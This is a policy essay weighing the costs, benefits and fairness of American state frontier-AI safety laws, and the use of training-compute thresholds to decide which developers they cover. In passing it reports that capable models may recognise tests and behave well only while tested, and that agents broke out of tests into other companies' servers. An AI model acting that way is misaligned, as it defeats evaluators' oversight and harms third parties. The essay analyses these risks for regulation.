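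It also includes a milder case, in which the regime lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25 percent to 10 percent. In both cases the regime cuts total hazard, the danger that builds up over the period, by the same proportion. A total hazard of h gives a chance of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−h). Lowering the chance from 75 percent to 40 percent therefore means lowering the hazard from 1.39 to 0.51, a cut of about 63 percent. The same cut lowers the milder case's hazard from 0.29 to 0.11, which gives a 10 percent chance.

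If a catastrophe cost $10 trillion, cutting its probability from 25 to 10 percent would be worth $1.5 trillion, or 5,000 times the $300 million in the table. At that ratio, the cost hardly matters, and the conclusion depends on whether the estimates are right. But this benefit can't be credited to the existing state laws, because none of them lets a government cap a company's risk.

The chance that a testing duty does any good is the chance that the danger is real multiplied by the chance that the duty works when the danger is real. That second chance may be lower than the duty's overall chance of working, because a model capable of causing a catastrophe may also be better at recognising a test and behaving well during it. If the danger has a one-in-five chance of being real and the duty has a one-in-two chance of working regardless of the danger, the duty has a one-in-ten chance of doing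 any good. If the duty works only one time in ten when the danger is real, that chance falls to one in 50.

Doubt about the danger is a reason to study it, and perhaps to wait. But if the doubt is about the duty, legislators have reason to look for a better one, because dropping it without a replacement would leave the danger just as great.

### Precaution and losses that nobody can undo

The precautionary principle holds that a lack of scientific certainty doesn't justify delaying measures against a serious threat. On this view, developers' critics don't have to prove that a catastrophe is likely before governments can act. Bommasani and colleagues make the related point that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without seeing one explode.

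Precaution can take cost into account. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* separates cost-benefit analysis, which asks whether a goal is worth its cost, from cost-effectiveness, which asks for the cheapest way to reach a goal already chosen. The United Nations climate convention asks for precautionary measures that are cost-effective. According to the paper, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, insists only on the least costly means where there is a risk of catastrophe, not on cost-benefit analysis. If an independent audit and a security inspection would lower the risk equally, a regulator should choose the cheaper, but cost-effectiveness doesn't determine how much risk to remove.

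*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests building in a margin of safety by setting a stricter limit on risk where the uncertainty is greater. Engineers do the same when they design a bridge to hold several times the heaviest load they expect.

Opponents reply that precaution can also be a reason not to slow AI down. If AI could help doctors cure a disease, delaying it also poses an uncertain but serious threat, so a strict precautionary principle would forbid both delaying it and not delaying it. Critics have also accused governments of using precaution to shut out foreign products. The disease argument is a strong objection to a ban or a long pause, but a weak one to requiring a report that a developer can write while continuing its work.

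A better argument for early action is that a legislature can repeal a useless duty, with society losing only what it spent in the meantime, but nobody can reverse an epidemic. Suppose legislators could wait three years for better evidence. Imposing the duties for those three years would cost $900 million. If the duties are needed and would lower the yearly probability of a $1 trillion disaster by half a percentage point, going without them for three years would add $15 billion of expected harm. The duties are then worth having during the wait if the chance that they are both needed and effective is more than 6 percent.

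A regulator can also choose a rule without estimating how likely each possible world is. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies this method to a model of how companies divide computing power between safety and other work. A rule's "regret" in a given world is how much higher the probability of catastrophe would be than under the best rule a fully informed regulator could have picked. The regulator chooses the rule whose largest regret across the possible worlds is smallest.

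| Share of computing power kept for safety | Chance of catastrophe if safety research also speeds up dangerous abilities | Chance if it doesn't | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| 30% | 24% | 26% | 6 points |
| 50% | 35% | 20% | 15 points |

The middle rule is never the best, but it is never much worse than the best, so the method selects it. The method is useful when experts can't agree on the odds, but its answer depends on which worlds the regulator lists. Adding an unlikely third world in which the middle rule does very badly could change the choice, since the method gives a far-fetched world as much weight as a probable one.

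### Paying to find out

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data. *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a partial solution, because officials can use the evidence that companies must disclose to write better rules later. A disclosure duty can therefore be worthwhile even if it prevents no harm by itself.

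A hypothetical strict regime costs $2 billion a year and, if the danger is real, prevents $10 billion of harm a year. If the danger has a one-in-ten chance of being real, the regime prevents $1 billion of harm a year on average, which is less than it costs, so lawmakers should reject it. If they could first learn whether the danger is real, they would adopt the regime only when it was needed and gain $8 billion a year one time in ten, or $800 million a year on average. A reporting duty that costs $50 million a year is therefore worth its cost if it has more than a one-in-sixteen chance of revealing in time whether the danger is real.

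The Active Site trial is a good small example of useful information. After forecasters had seen its results and each other's estimates, the range of their views on the biological risk narrowed notably. They also said that if a repeat of the trial found that models made people five times as successful, they would consider an outbreak twice as likely. When information is useful, people know beforehand what each possible answer would mean. SB 53 doesn't require such a trial. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, developers need only explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risk.

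The reports' value also depends on whether they cover the right events. The New York and Illinois acts count a loss of control only when someone is hurt, so an agent that broke out of a test and entered another company's servers might not qualify under that heading, even though investigators would want to know about such a near miss. An air-safety agency that heard only about crashes would learn much more slowly than one that also heard about near collisions.

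Finally, someone has to be willing to act on the reports. In November 2026 the Governor of California published recommendations that go well beyond disclosure. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout a model's development, order a shutdown in an emergency, and be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successor without human input. Officials evidently do respond to evidence, but they made these proposals before California had published any summary of the incident reports it receives. We therefore can't yet give SB 53 much credit for the proposals, although confidential reports may have influenced them.

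*Trust but Verify* is well informed, though one of its authors now works at Anthropic and another works at the California office that receives the incident reports. Its claim that disclosure will lead to better policy is reasonable, but the law hasn't been in effect long enough for anyone to test it.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

In the last row of the table, duties costing $300 million are worth their cost if they lower the yearly probability of a $10 trillion loss by three in 100,000. An advocate could also count everyone who would never be born if humans went extinct, making the loss a thousand times larger. The duties would then need to lower the probability by only three in 100 million. No test or forecast can distinguish a reduction that small from zero, so no evidence could show that the advocate is wrong.

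If a tiny chance of preventing extinction were enough to justify a measure, almost any measure would qualify, including some that contradict each other. One person could demand a ban on frontier AI because the ban would have a three in 100 million chance of preventing extinction. Another could demand subsidies for frontier AI because the technology would have a four in 100 million chance of curing a plague that would otherwise kill everyone. When the possible losses are that large, the conclusion depends on which tiny probability each person happens to choose.

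Supporters of the laws can avoid this problem by leaving out the largest losses. If an epidemic kills only 100,000 people, the minimum in the forecast question, the rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent in the median expert's forecast above adds 1,200 expected deaths a year. At about $8 million a death, the value implied by the bioterrorism study, the expected loss is roughly $10 billion a year. To break even, duties costing $300 million would have to remove 3 percent of the added risk, or 30 percent if they have only a one-in-ten chance of working.

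This argument is much more useful because people can disagree about it and change their minds. Nobody needs to believe in extinction risk to accept it. It also shifts attention to the weakest part of the case, which is how much risk the duties would remove. Removing 3 percent of the added risk sounds easy for serious precautions, but 30 percent is a lot to expect from publication and incident reports. If the duties cost $50 million, the figures fall to 0.5 and 5 percent, and the case becomes much easier to make.

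### Rules that set too early

Early rules can be hard to change, and a mistake in them can spread. Any flaw in the definitions that New York and Illinois took from California now exists in three states. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point about the internet, where early technical choices persisted even after their risks became clear. They use the example to argue for building safety in from the start, but a critic of regulation can use it equally well, because errors in early laws can also persist.

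This is a reason for caution about what goes into the first rules, and it led some people to recommend starting with reporting. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, thought it too early to write required tests into law because there was no agreement on which tests to run. They suggested that developers first report the assessments they were already doing, and that regulators turn the best of them into requirements over time. Staff from Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to the workshops, and Toner was on OpenAI's board, so the companies had some part in the discussion. But John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, which is generally wary of regulation, reached much the same view in October 2026. He called mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

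A reporting duty can go wrong, for example by leading companies to write long documents that nobody reads, but it is easier to replace than a required test that an industry has built its procedures around. Legislators can also plan for later changes to a law. California's Department of Technology may advise the Legislature on which developers the law should cover as the technology changes, though any change still requires the Legislature to act.

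California's new recommendations would add standards and powers of intervention to the state's existing disclosure duties, and their costs and benefits need to be weighed separately. If the existing duties cost $50 million and the new ones added $250 million, the new duties would have to prevent at least $250 million of harm beyond what disclosure already prevents. If the two were assessed together, a cheap duty that works well could make an expensive one that does nothing look worthwhile.

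## Is it fair that a few carry duties whose benefit everyone shares?

A duty can prevent far more harm than it costs and still fall on the wrong people. If a village makes its carpenter dig a well alone, it gets as much water as if everyone had shared the work. Philosophers and economists have proposed several principles for sharing the cost of something that benefits many people. Three of them give definite answers for the earlier example, in which a safety measure costs $20 million and yields $100 million in benefits: $10 million to large developers, $2 million to small developers and $88 million to the public. Figures below are in millions of dollars unless otherwise stated.

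### Paying in proportion to benefit

Under the benefit principle, people should pay for a shared good in proportion to what they gain from it. The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl gave the principle its best-known form in 1919. In his scheme, each person pays a separate price for the same public good. The prices are set so that together they cover the cost and everyone, given their own price, wants the same amount of the good.

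Take the developer that can test a model for up to five weeks at a cost of 20 a week, where the successive weeks prevent harm worth 100, 80, 50, 30 and 15. Suppose the large developers always receive 10 percent of the benefit, the small ones 2 percent and the public 88 percent. Lindahl's prices divide the weekly cost in the same proportions, so they are 2, 0.4 and 17.6. The fourth week is worth 3 to the large developers, 0.6 to the small ones and 26.4 to the public, so each group would buy it. The fifth is worth 1.5, 0.3 and 13.2, less than each group's price. All three groups therefore choose four weeks, which also gives the greatest total benefit after costs.

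This scheme is attractive because nobody loses. For the single measure that costs 20, the large developers pay 2 and gain 10, and the public pays 17.6 and gains 88. The large developers' best argument against paying the whole 20 is that they would lose a net 10, while the public would get for free something it would gladly have paid for.

Collecting the money from everyone who benefits would be hard. People can enjoy a public good whether or not they pay for it, so they have a reason to understate what it is worth to them, as the economist Paul Samuelson pointed out in 1954. Each person's share would also be tiny, about a fifth of a cent if the cost were split among all 8 billion people. A government could roughly solve both problems by paying out of taxes.

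A more serious problem is that the benefit principle counts any loss a person avoids as a benefit, no matter who would have caused it. Suppose a company's dam above a town begins to crack. Repairs cost 20, and if the dam burst, the company would lose 10 and the townspeople 90. Under the principle, the town owes 18 of the 20. If the town grew until a flood would cost it 190, the company's share of the repair would fall from 2 to 1 because its dam endangered more people.

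Almost nobody would accept that bill. The company is offering the townspeople nothing in exchange for their money, because they, like the villagers below the quarry, were already entitled to be safe from it.

Some safety work, such as building a test that rivals can use, addresses more than a developer's own risks. Suppose 16 of the 20 goes toward making the developers' own models safe and 4 goes toward tests for everybody. The benefit principle is a sensible way to share the 4, of which the public would owe about 3.5, but sharing the 16 requires some other principle.

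### Paying for the risk you create

The polluter-pays principle is that whoever creates a risk or harm should pay to reduce it. Henry Shue's *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), on the costs of climate change, begins with parents teaching their children to clean up their own mess. If a factory owner keeps the profits and leaves the smoke to the neighbours, he has no reason to make less smoke, and he has made himself better off by harming them without asking them.

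Shue concludes that the people who bore the cost may demand that whoever took advantage of them carry extra burdens in future, at least equal to that advantage. He distinguishes this from the weaker polluter-pays rule that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted in 1974. That rule makes polluters cover the cost of future pollution but not past pollution. The AI laws are closer to the weaker rule, because no AI catastrophe has yet left anyone owing for past harm.

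The law professor Gabriel Weil's 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?* applies the idea to frontier AI through strict liability. Under this rule, someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries that result, even if he took every reasonable precaution. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer that had run all the usual tests would probably owe nothing to the victims of a scam run on its model. Weil would apply strict liability to frontier models instead. He argues that if a model's benefits exceed its risks, the developer and its customers should be willing to pay for the harm and carry on.

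Someone could accept that polluters should pay for the harm they cause and still oppose the safety statutes, which impose duties before any harm occurs. But a bankrupt company can't compensate anyone, and Weil accepts that ordinary damages fail for the largest disasters. He would add punitive damages when a small accident shows that a company had risked an enormous one. If about 1,000 such accidents occur for every catastrophe, courts can charge for harms up to 1,000 times the largest sum a company could insure. If only about ten occur, the threat of punitive damages is probably too weak. Requiring precautions is another way to make a developer bear a cost that it couldn't pay later.

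Shue's distinction between responsibility and punishment answers large developers who might say that nobody intended any harm. It would be unfair to make a factory owner pay double or triple damages for effects nobody could have foreseen, but it is fair to make him pay for the damage itself. If he could say "I broke it, but I want you to clean it up", he would be treating his neighbours as servants. AI developers also can't claim that the danger was unforeseeable, because the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public statement in 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

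They might also say that everyone imposes risks on everyone else. The legal scholar Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, since each gains the same freedom in return. Drivers are a good example. But this agreement depends on the risks being mutual, and the people whom a frontier model endangers can't impose a comparable risk on its developer.

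In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) reports Fried's suggestion and then asks when people who restrict a dangerous activity owe compensation to the person they restrict. His answer is notable because he was a libertarian and generally hostile to imposed obligations. If a manufacturer wants to use a very risky process, the people living nearby may forbid it and owe him nothing. But if they forbid a person with epilepsy to drive, they should compensate him for what he loses, for example by paying for taxis, because driving is a normal and important part of almost everyone's life.

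Training a frontier model is much more like the dangerous process in Nozick's example, since only a few companies do it. Nozick admits that the comparison depends on how we describe the activity, because using a dangerous process is also a way of "earning a living", which everyone does. A developer could say the same about training models. But Nozick adds that losing one's most profitable option doesn't put anyone below the normal level, and a safety duty doesn't take that option away.

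### Paying according to means

The ability-to-pay principle is the view that those who can bear a cost most easily should bear more of it. Shue illustrates it with three people who have yearly incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900. If each gives a third, they contribute $3,000, $1,000 and $300. The poorest is left with $600 but needs $750 a year to survive, while the other two are only inconvenienced. Splitting the same total into equal sums would be even worse, since each share would be more than the poorest person's whole income.

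The usual objection is that charging the successful a higher rate discourages success. Shue treats this as a caution, not a refutation. People need some incentive to produce more, but nobody has shown that they need the largest possible one, and how much they need is a question of fact in each case. A bill of a few million dollars is too small to discourage the largest developers. Obligations that all begin at a single threshold are more likely to discourage a firm just below it from growing.

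A better objection applies when the payers are companies, because a company's revenue doesn't show how rich its owners are. A dollar means less to a richer person, and one estimate made for regulatory analysis implies that doubling someone's income cuts the value of an extra dollar to about 38 percent of what it was. A company has no standard of living, so its owners bear any sacrifice. A retired teacher may own shares in the largest developer through a pension fund, while a billionaire pays all the bills of a start-up with no revenue. Charging by revenue would then take money from the teacher and none from the billionaire.

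So the principle only partly applies to companies. It gives a good reason not to impose a fixed bill that would close a firm like Ashgrove, the invented developer with revenue of $520 million, but a weaker reason to charge Anthropic extra merely because it is big.

### Dividing the cost of 20

To apply these principles, suppose that large developers create 90 percent of the risk and small ones 10 percent. Suppose also that large developers have combined revenue of $98 billion, small ones have $2 billion, and the taxpaying public has an income of $9,900 billion. All these figures are invented.

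| How to share the cost | Large developers | Small developers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| By benefit | 2 | 0.4 | 17.6 |
| By risk created | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| By revenue, among developers only | 19.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| By income, with the public included | 0.2 | Under 0.01 | 19.8 |

A benefit shared by all doesn't by itself justify a heavier duty on a few. The fact that everyone gains from safety is a reason for everyone to contribute to it. The case for placing heavier duties on large developers rests on the risk they create and, when lawmakers choose among developers, on their greater resources.

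In the last row, the public pays nearly everything again, because all the taxpayers together are much richer than the AI industry. But Shue states his principle for parties "all of whom are bound to contribute" to a common effort, so ability to pay can divide a bill among people who already owe it but can't establish that they owe it. The polluter-pays principle establishes that developers owe the cost of making their own models safe, and ability to pay can then adjust their shares. Under the second row, the small developers would give up 0.1 percent of their revenue and the large ones about 0.02 percent, which is a reason to move some of the small developers' 2 to the large ones.

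Shue combines principles in a similar way. He uses contribution to the problem, ability to pay, and a guaranteed minimum, under which people who lack the essentials of a decent life shouldn't have to pay even for their own cooperation. The three rest on different reasons, but each implies that wealthy industrialised countries should bear the initial cost of dealing with global environmental damage. His conclusion is much harder to reject as a result, because a reader who rejects one principle can still reach it by another. He doesn't rely on the benefit countries get from a stable climate.

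The three principles place the heaviest duties on the same countries because the countries that emitted most are also rich. The same argument works for AI only as long as the developers with the most revenue also create most of the risk. If a small firm released the most dangerous model of the year, the principles would no longer all place the heaviest duties on the same developers.

The Pew Center on Global Climate Change (1998) proposed weighing responsibility, ability to pay and the opportunity to reduce emissions. Opportunity matters for AI because only the developer can retrain or withdraw its model. That is a reason for the developer to do the work, but others could still pay for it. The philosopher Simon Caney, also writing on climate change, thinks that the polluter-pays principle has limits and that some form of ability to pay must play a crucial role. For example, a developer that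 has gone bankrupt or operates beyond the reach of the courts can't be made to pay, so somebody else has to pay for the protection.

Countries had a related argument when they negotiated the UN climate convention. Blomquist and colleagues recount that developing countries feared limits on emissions would hold back their growth, and that the convention adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under it, every country has some duty, but the duties differ, as they do between the two tiers of the American state laws.

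### Doing a fair share of a joint effort

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed the principle of fair play in 1955. It states that people who restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. If a town's residents stop watering their lawns during a drought so that the taps keep running, a neighbour who goes on watering treats them unfairly. Lecture notes from Pomona College explain that Hart was concerned with equal freedom, because the people who hold back have less freedom than the neighbour until he does the same.

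If large AI developers test carefully and delay risky releases, every AI company gains from the public's trust and from the absence of a disaster. Large developers can therefore object that a smaller frontier developer is free-riding if it enjoys these benefits without taking comparable care. The objection is weaker against the public, since most people have no model to hold back.

A handout on fairness from the University of Toronto (2011) considers the objection that enjoying a public good harms no one, because it leaves no less for others. It replies that the good costs something to provide, so if some beneficiaries don't pay, the others have to pay more or go without. This reply applies to the cost of supervision in New York and Illinois, where large developers pay for an office that also reads small developers' reports. It doesn't apply to the cost of a safety framework, because Anthropic's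 framework costs the same whether or not Ashgrove writes one.

Nozick rejected the whole principle. In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system and assign each of 365 adults one day a year to play records and tell stories over it. You have sometimes opened your window to listen. Nozick thinks you don't have to give up your day when it comes, because you may prefer a free day to a year of broadcasts and nobody asked you. Even if the broadcasts are just worth a day to you, your neighbours may enjoy them far more, and it is unclear why the person who gains least should do as much as the rest. Nor can someone throw a book into your house and then demand payment, and his claim is even weaker if he also benefits from throwing it, for example by getting exercise.

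A developer that makes the world safer can't charge the public for a benefit it didn't request, especially if the developer did the work for its own reasons. For the same reason, a legislature can't claim that a developer owes a contribution simply because it benefits from a safe society.

Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, replies that Nozick chose trivial goods. Replace the broadcasts with the defence of a small territory whose neighbours have threatened to massacre its people, and a healthy resident who refuses to serve looks like a free rider even though he never agreed to the scheme. Klosko concludes that people can owe a share of a public good they didn't choose if three conditions hold:

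- The good is worth its cost to those who have to contribute.
- Everyone can be presumed to need it for an acceptable life.
- The scheme shares its benefits and burdens fairly.

He still relied on these conditions in his later *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*. Preventing a catastrophe meets the second, since physical security is one of his examples.

The first condition is harder to apply. The large developers in the example would pay 20 and gain 10, so the measure isn't worth it to them. Klosko, however, compares costs and benefits for the community as a whole, and so for its typical member. An army may send some soldiers on a much more dangerous mission than others if it has good reason to and chooses them fairly. On this view the measure easily meets the condition, because the community gains 100 for 20 spent, and the developers' special ability to do the work is a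 good reason to choose them.

Other philosophers hold that a person can owe a duty of fair play only if he himself comes out ahead. On that view, the large developers would owe less than 10, and others would have to cover the rest. The two sides still disagree. The soldiers' case is strong because the whole army would otherwise lose, but a developer, unlike a conscript, could stop making frontier models. That freedom makes its burden easier to justify, though the justification then rests mainly on its choice to run the risk.

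Klosko also allows a scheme that provides something essential to add less essential things. The scheme's supporters bear the burden of proof at first, but once someone is under an obligation, that person must show that the added duties have made the whole package unfair or no longer worth its burdens. Legislators who had justified a testing duty could then require a developer to pay for supervising other companies, and the developer would have to prove that the total had become excessive. A critic could fairly object that this lets legislators attach a series of weakly justified duties to one strong one.

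### What staying in business is worth

A defender of the benefit principle could say that the example understates what large developers gain. Governments might ban frontier models after a catastrophe, so preventing one protects the developers' right to operate. If that protection were worth an extra 80 to them, they would gain 90, as much as everyone else combined, and would owe half of the 20.

This correction is fair, though a ban would also hurt small developers and customers, so their gains would have to be counted as higher too. But companies that gain 90 from a measure costing 20 hardly need a law to make them pay for it.

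A state might instead say that it gives developers the right to operate and may impose duties in return. New York, for instance, won't let a large developer operate its model there without a current disclosure statement. But a state could turn any freedom into a benefit by forbidding it and then allowing it on conditions, so it needs a good reason to forbid the activity. The obvious reason here is that frontier models are dangerous to other people, which is the polluter-pays argument again.

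### A careful large firm beside a careless small one

Suppose a large developer spends heavily on safeguards and has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, while a small one spends little and has a 0.9 percent chance. If they split the cost of 20 in proportion to these risks, the large developer pays 2 and the small one 18. If they split it in proportion to revenue, as in the table above, the large developer pays 19.6 and the small one 0.4.

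The large firm has a strong objection to the second bill, because it has already paid for its own care and must now pay for somebody else's carelessness. The small firm can answer that a bill of 18 might close it. Nozick discusses people who can't afford to compensate anyone they might injure. Forbidding all of them to act would restrict many people who would never have hurt anyone, but he also asks, "Why should some have to bear the costs of others' freedom?"

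The difficulty eases once we separate who should act from who should pay. Only the small firm can fix its own model, and its lack of money doesn't make the model any less dangerous, so it should fix the model or not release it. Its lack of money is a reason for others to help with the cost, but that is a separate question.

Fairness also depends on whether the law measures risk before or after a firm takes precautions. If it charges firms for the risk that remains afterward, careful firms pay less, which is fair and encourages care. But officials can't easily see how careful a firm has been, and they can more easily find out how capable its model is. A charge based on capability alone is simpler, though it treats careful and careless firms alike.

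### Profiting from a model without building it

Many companies make money from frontier models they didn't develop, by selling chips, renting out data centres or building products on the models. Large developers can reasonably ask why these companies carry none of the duties.

Nozick's discussion of pollution gives the complaint some support. When aircraft noise lowers the value of nearby homes, a society could leave the loss with the homeowners, spread it across everyone, or place it on those who gain from the flights (the airports, the airlines and finally the passengers). He thinks the last option is fairest. Homeowners would then benefit from soundproofing but pay nothing for it, because they aren't the ones who gain from the flights.

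Applied to AI, this would move the cost away from the people safety protects and towards everyone who gains from frontier models. If large developers received 30 percent of those gains, their suppliers 25 percent and their customers 45 percent, they would pay 6, 5 and 9 of the 20 respectively. The developers' 6 is a third of what they would owe if we divided the cost by risk. Shue made a related accusation against rich countries in an essay for the Mary Robinson Foundation's *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (2015), that they were trying to keep all the benefits of economic activity while spreading the costs of carbon pollution across the planet.

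The developers' defenders might also argue that the public benefits from AI. Rich countries made the same argument about medicines and technology that reached poor countries, and Shue replied that poor countries had mostly paid for what they got. AI companies' paying customers have also paid, but people who use free chatbots haven't, so Shue's reply doesn't cover them. The question of payment doesn't arise for people who have never used AI, though they share the danger.

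There are good reasons to put the duty on the developer even if others should share the cost. The developer controls the model, and regulators can supervise a few developers far more easily than thousands of companies that use their products. The developer can also recover some costs through its prices. But most of the American duties impose fixed costs, which companies mostly can't pass on, so customers will probably contribute very little. Customers would contribute more under Weil's strict liability, because a developer's expected damages grow as more people use its model.

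### Equal duties or equal sacrifice?

Equal treatment could mean that every developer of an equally dangerous model has the same duties. The best argument for this is that a person killed by a small company's model loses as much as one killed by a large company's, and neither agreed to accept less protection because the company was short of money.

Fairness could also mean that every developer makes an equal sacrifice. The same bill is a far heavier burden for Ashgrove than for Anthropic. As in Shue's example of three incomes, charging everyone the same amount can leave them in very unequal positions.

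It is hard to achieve both. For Ashgrove to spend the same share of its revenue as Anthropic, its yearly audit bill would have to fall from the earlier guess of $5 million to about $80,000, and no auditor could examine a frontier developer properly for that. Even a much simpler audit, at $500,000, would cost Ashgrove about six times the share of revenue that Anthropic pays.

The two ideas conflict less if we apply them to different things. The level of care should depend on the danger, so a model that could help someone make a virus needs equally good safeguards no matter who built it. The proof a company must give of its care can depend more on its resources. Ashgrove might write a shorter framework and have an audit every second year, but it couldn't skip the tests for dangerous capabilities. The state laws exempt smaller frontier developers from the framework altogether, which is much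 harder to justify than giving them less paperwork.

A large developer could object that the duties are still unequal, because it must produce more proof of the same care. That is true, and the developer has a real grievance if the extra proof does nothing for safety. If the extra proof improves safety, the grievance is smaller, since the large developer can afford to produce it and a smaller one can't. Excusing everyone from the extra proof would treat companies alike but leave people less safe.

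### When the benefit shrinks or becomes doubtful

The principles give different results when a measure achieves less than people hoped. The table shows what the large developers would pay for the measure costing 20 if the total benefit fell but everyone's share of it stayed the same.

| Principle | Measure prevents 100 of harm | Prevents 25 | Prevents 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 2 | 2 | 0 |
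| Polluter pays | 18 | 18 | 0 for this measure, but still answerable for the harm |
| Ability to pay, among developers | 19.6 | 19.6 | 19.6 if the law still requires the measure |
| Fair play | A fair share | Probably nothing | Nothing |

Under the benefit principle, what a group owes depends on its share of the total benefit, and no one owes anything if that total is less than the cost. If the public's benefit falls from 88 to 28 and nothing else changes, the large developers receive a quarter of the total benefit and owe 5. Their bill rises because safety has become less valuable to others.

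The principle of ability to pay divides the cost of a safety measure without regard to its benefit. It would divide the cost of a useless measure in the same way as that of a good one, so it cannot be the reason for adopting a measure.

Under the polluter-pays principle, doubt about the danger has different consequences from doubt about the safety measure. If the danger does not exist, there is no polluter and nobody owes anything. If the danger is real but the measure doesn't work, the developer may refuse the measure but still owes people a precaution that works or compensation for the harm.

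The principle of fair play has the strictest conditions. Klosko requires the benefits to clearly outweigh the burdens, and he thinks the duty ends when the burdens come close to the benefits. A measure that costs 20 and prevents 25 in harm therefore probably wouldn't bind anyone. A very small chance of success also ends the duty, even when the good at stake is enormous. His example is Melos, a Greek island that faced an overwhelming Athenian army. The Melians valued their freedom above everything, but because resistance was almost certain to fail, he doesn't think they could oblige an unwilling citizen to fight.

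The same reasoning protects developers from speculative duties. If a safety measure would be worth 100 but has only a one-in-ten chance of working, it is worth 10 on average, and legislators can't claim that a developer owes it as a fair share of a common effort. They would have to argue that the developer itself creates the risk. It is then much less clear that doubt about the measure should count in the developer's favour, because the developer chose to build the model, profits from it and knows more than anyone else about what it can do.

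## Does the threshold pick out the developers who create the risk?

The best argument for heavier duties on a few firms is that those firms create more of the risk. But the laws select firms by the number of operations used to train a model, and in the American states also by revenue, rather than by measuring risk. If those numbers are poor indicators of danger, the laws burden some harmless firms and leave out some dangerous ones.

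The record so far mildly supports the laws. The break-ins that came to light in 2026 involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the kind of firms legislators had in mind. But a company with a large security team is also more likely to notice when its model breaks into someone else's server, while a break-in by a small developer's model might go unnoticed and unreported.

### Why legislators chose training compute

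The AI policy researcher Lennart Heim set out the case for compute in April 2024. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, gives six reasons:

- Models trained with more compute are usually more capable, and more capable models can do more harm.
- Anyone with the model's specifications or the hardware records can calculate the figure cheaply.
- A developer can't easily cut compute without making its model weaker, whereas it could adjust a model's score on a particular test.
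- The developer knows the figure before training starts, so it can protect the model from thieves in advance.
- A cloud provider can check the total without seeing how the model works.
- A run that is ten times larger costs about ten times as much, so a high threshold leaves out start-ups and universities.

Only the first reason concerns risk, and Heim calls it perhaps the most controversial. The next four explain why the threshold is practical to enforce. The last implies that the threshold selects firms with money, which matters under the ability-to-pay principle but doesn't show that those firms create the risk, as the polluter-pays principle requires.

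Compute predicts capability best when models are otherwise alike. If one company trains two models in the same month by the same method, the one with ten times the compute will almost certainly be more capable. Compute predicts capability less well across different companies or years, but a legal threshold has to cover models from all of them.

The type of training data matters too. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. When Heim wrote, no publicly known model had passed the general threshold, but one seemed to have passed the biological one. The three state acts set no lower threshold for biological models, although they list biological weapons among the dangers.

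Heim therefore argues that the threshold should trigger closer scrutiny of a model but shouldn't by itself determine which rules apply. An airport metal detector works similarly, since it stops many people who are only wearing belt buckles, and a guard then checks them. LawAI, a legal research institute that commented on a draft of the California report by Bommasani and colleagues, likewise calls compute thresholds an excellent initial filter and tests of capability a particularly promising complement.

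European law partly follows this design, because a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The American states use revenue as the second filter, so a firm that passes the compute threshold owes the heaviest duties if its revenue is high enough, regardless of what is known about its model.

### How a dangerous model can stay below the threshold

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2024 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026 and about 6 × 10^24 in 2028. The 2028 model would be just as dangerous, but it would fall below even the European threshold, so the law would no longer presume that it poses a systemic risk.

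California's vetoed bill SB 1047 tried to address this. As *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains, it would also have covered a smaller model if the developer expected it to match what a model trained with 10^26 operations could do in 2024. This rule follows ability more closely, but it loses some of the simplicity of a compute threshold because developers and regulators would have to agree on what a 2024 model could do and predict how a new model would perform.

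A developer can also use distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's answers. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and another firm uses its answers to train a model with 5 × 10^24. The second model may have much of the first one's skill in chemistry or hacking, yet it falls below every threshold. New York's act doesn't expressly count the larger model's compute toward the smaller model's total. An earlier text of the act did cover distilled models if the distillation cost at least $5 million. That minimum would have exempted a student who spent a few hundred dollars on distillation.

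Heavy computation at the time of use is harder to deal with because it needs no extra training. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers once may take only 10^24 if the model can reason for longer or try many times. For example, a model that finds a way into a computer system in 3 percent of its attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

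Making many attempts works best when the user can easily recognise a success. A hacker knows at once whether he has got in, but somebody designing a virus would have to test each candidate in a laboratory. So compute at the time of use probably weakens the threshold more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. It also changes who creates the risk, because the user or the company running the model pays for the 100 attempts, and the developer may know nothing about them.

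None of the thresholds that Ansari compares counts this kind of compute. He examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use, and finds that 15 already have commercial technology behind them. But none is adequate against a government determined to evade it. Anyone who can retrain a model can also remove the safeguards inside it. He still thinks compute thresholds are useful as a first screen.

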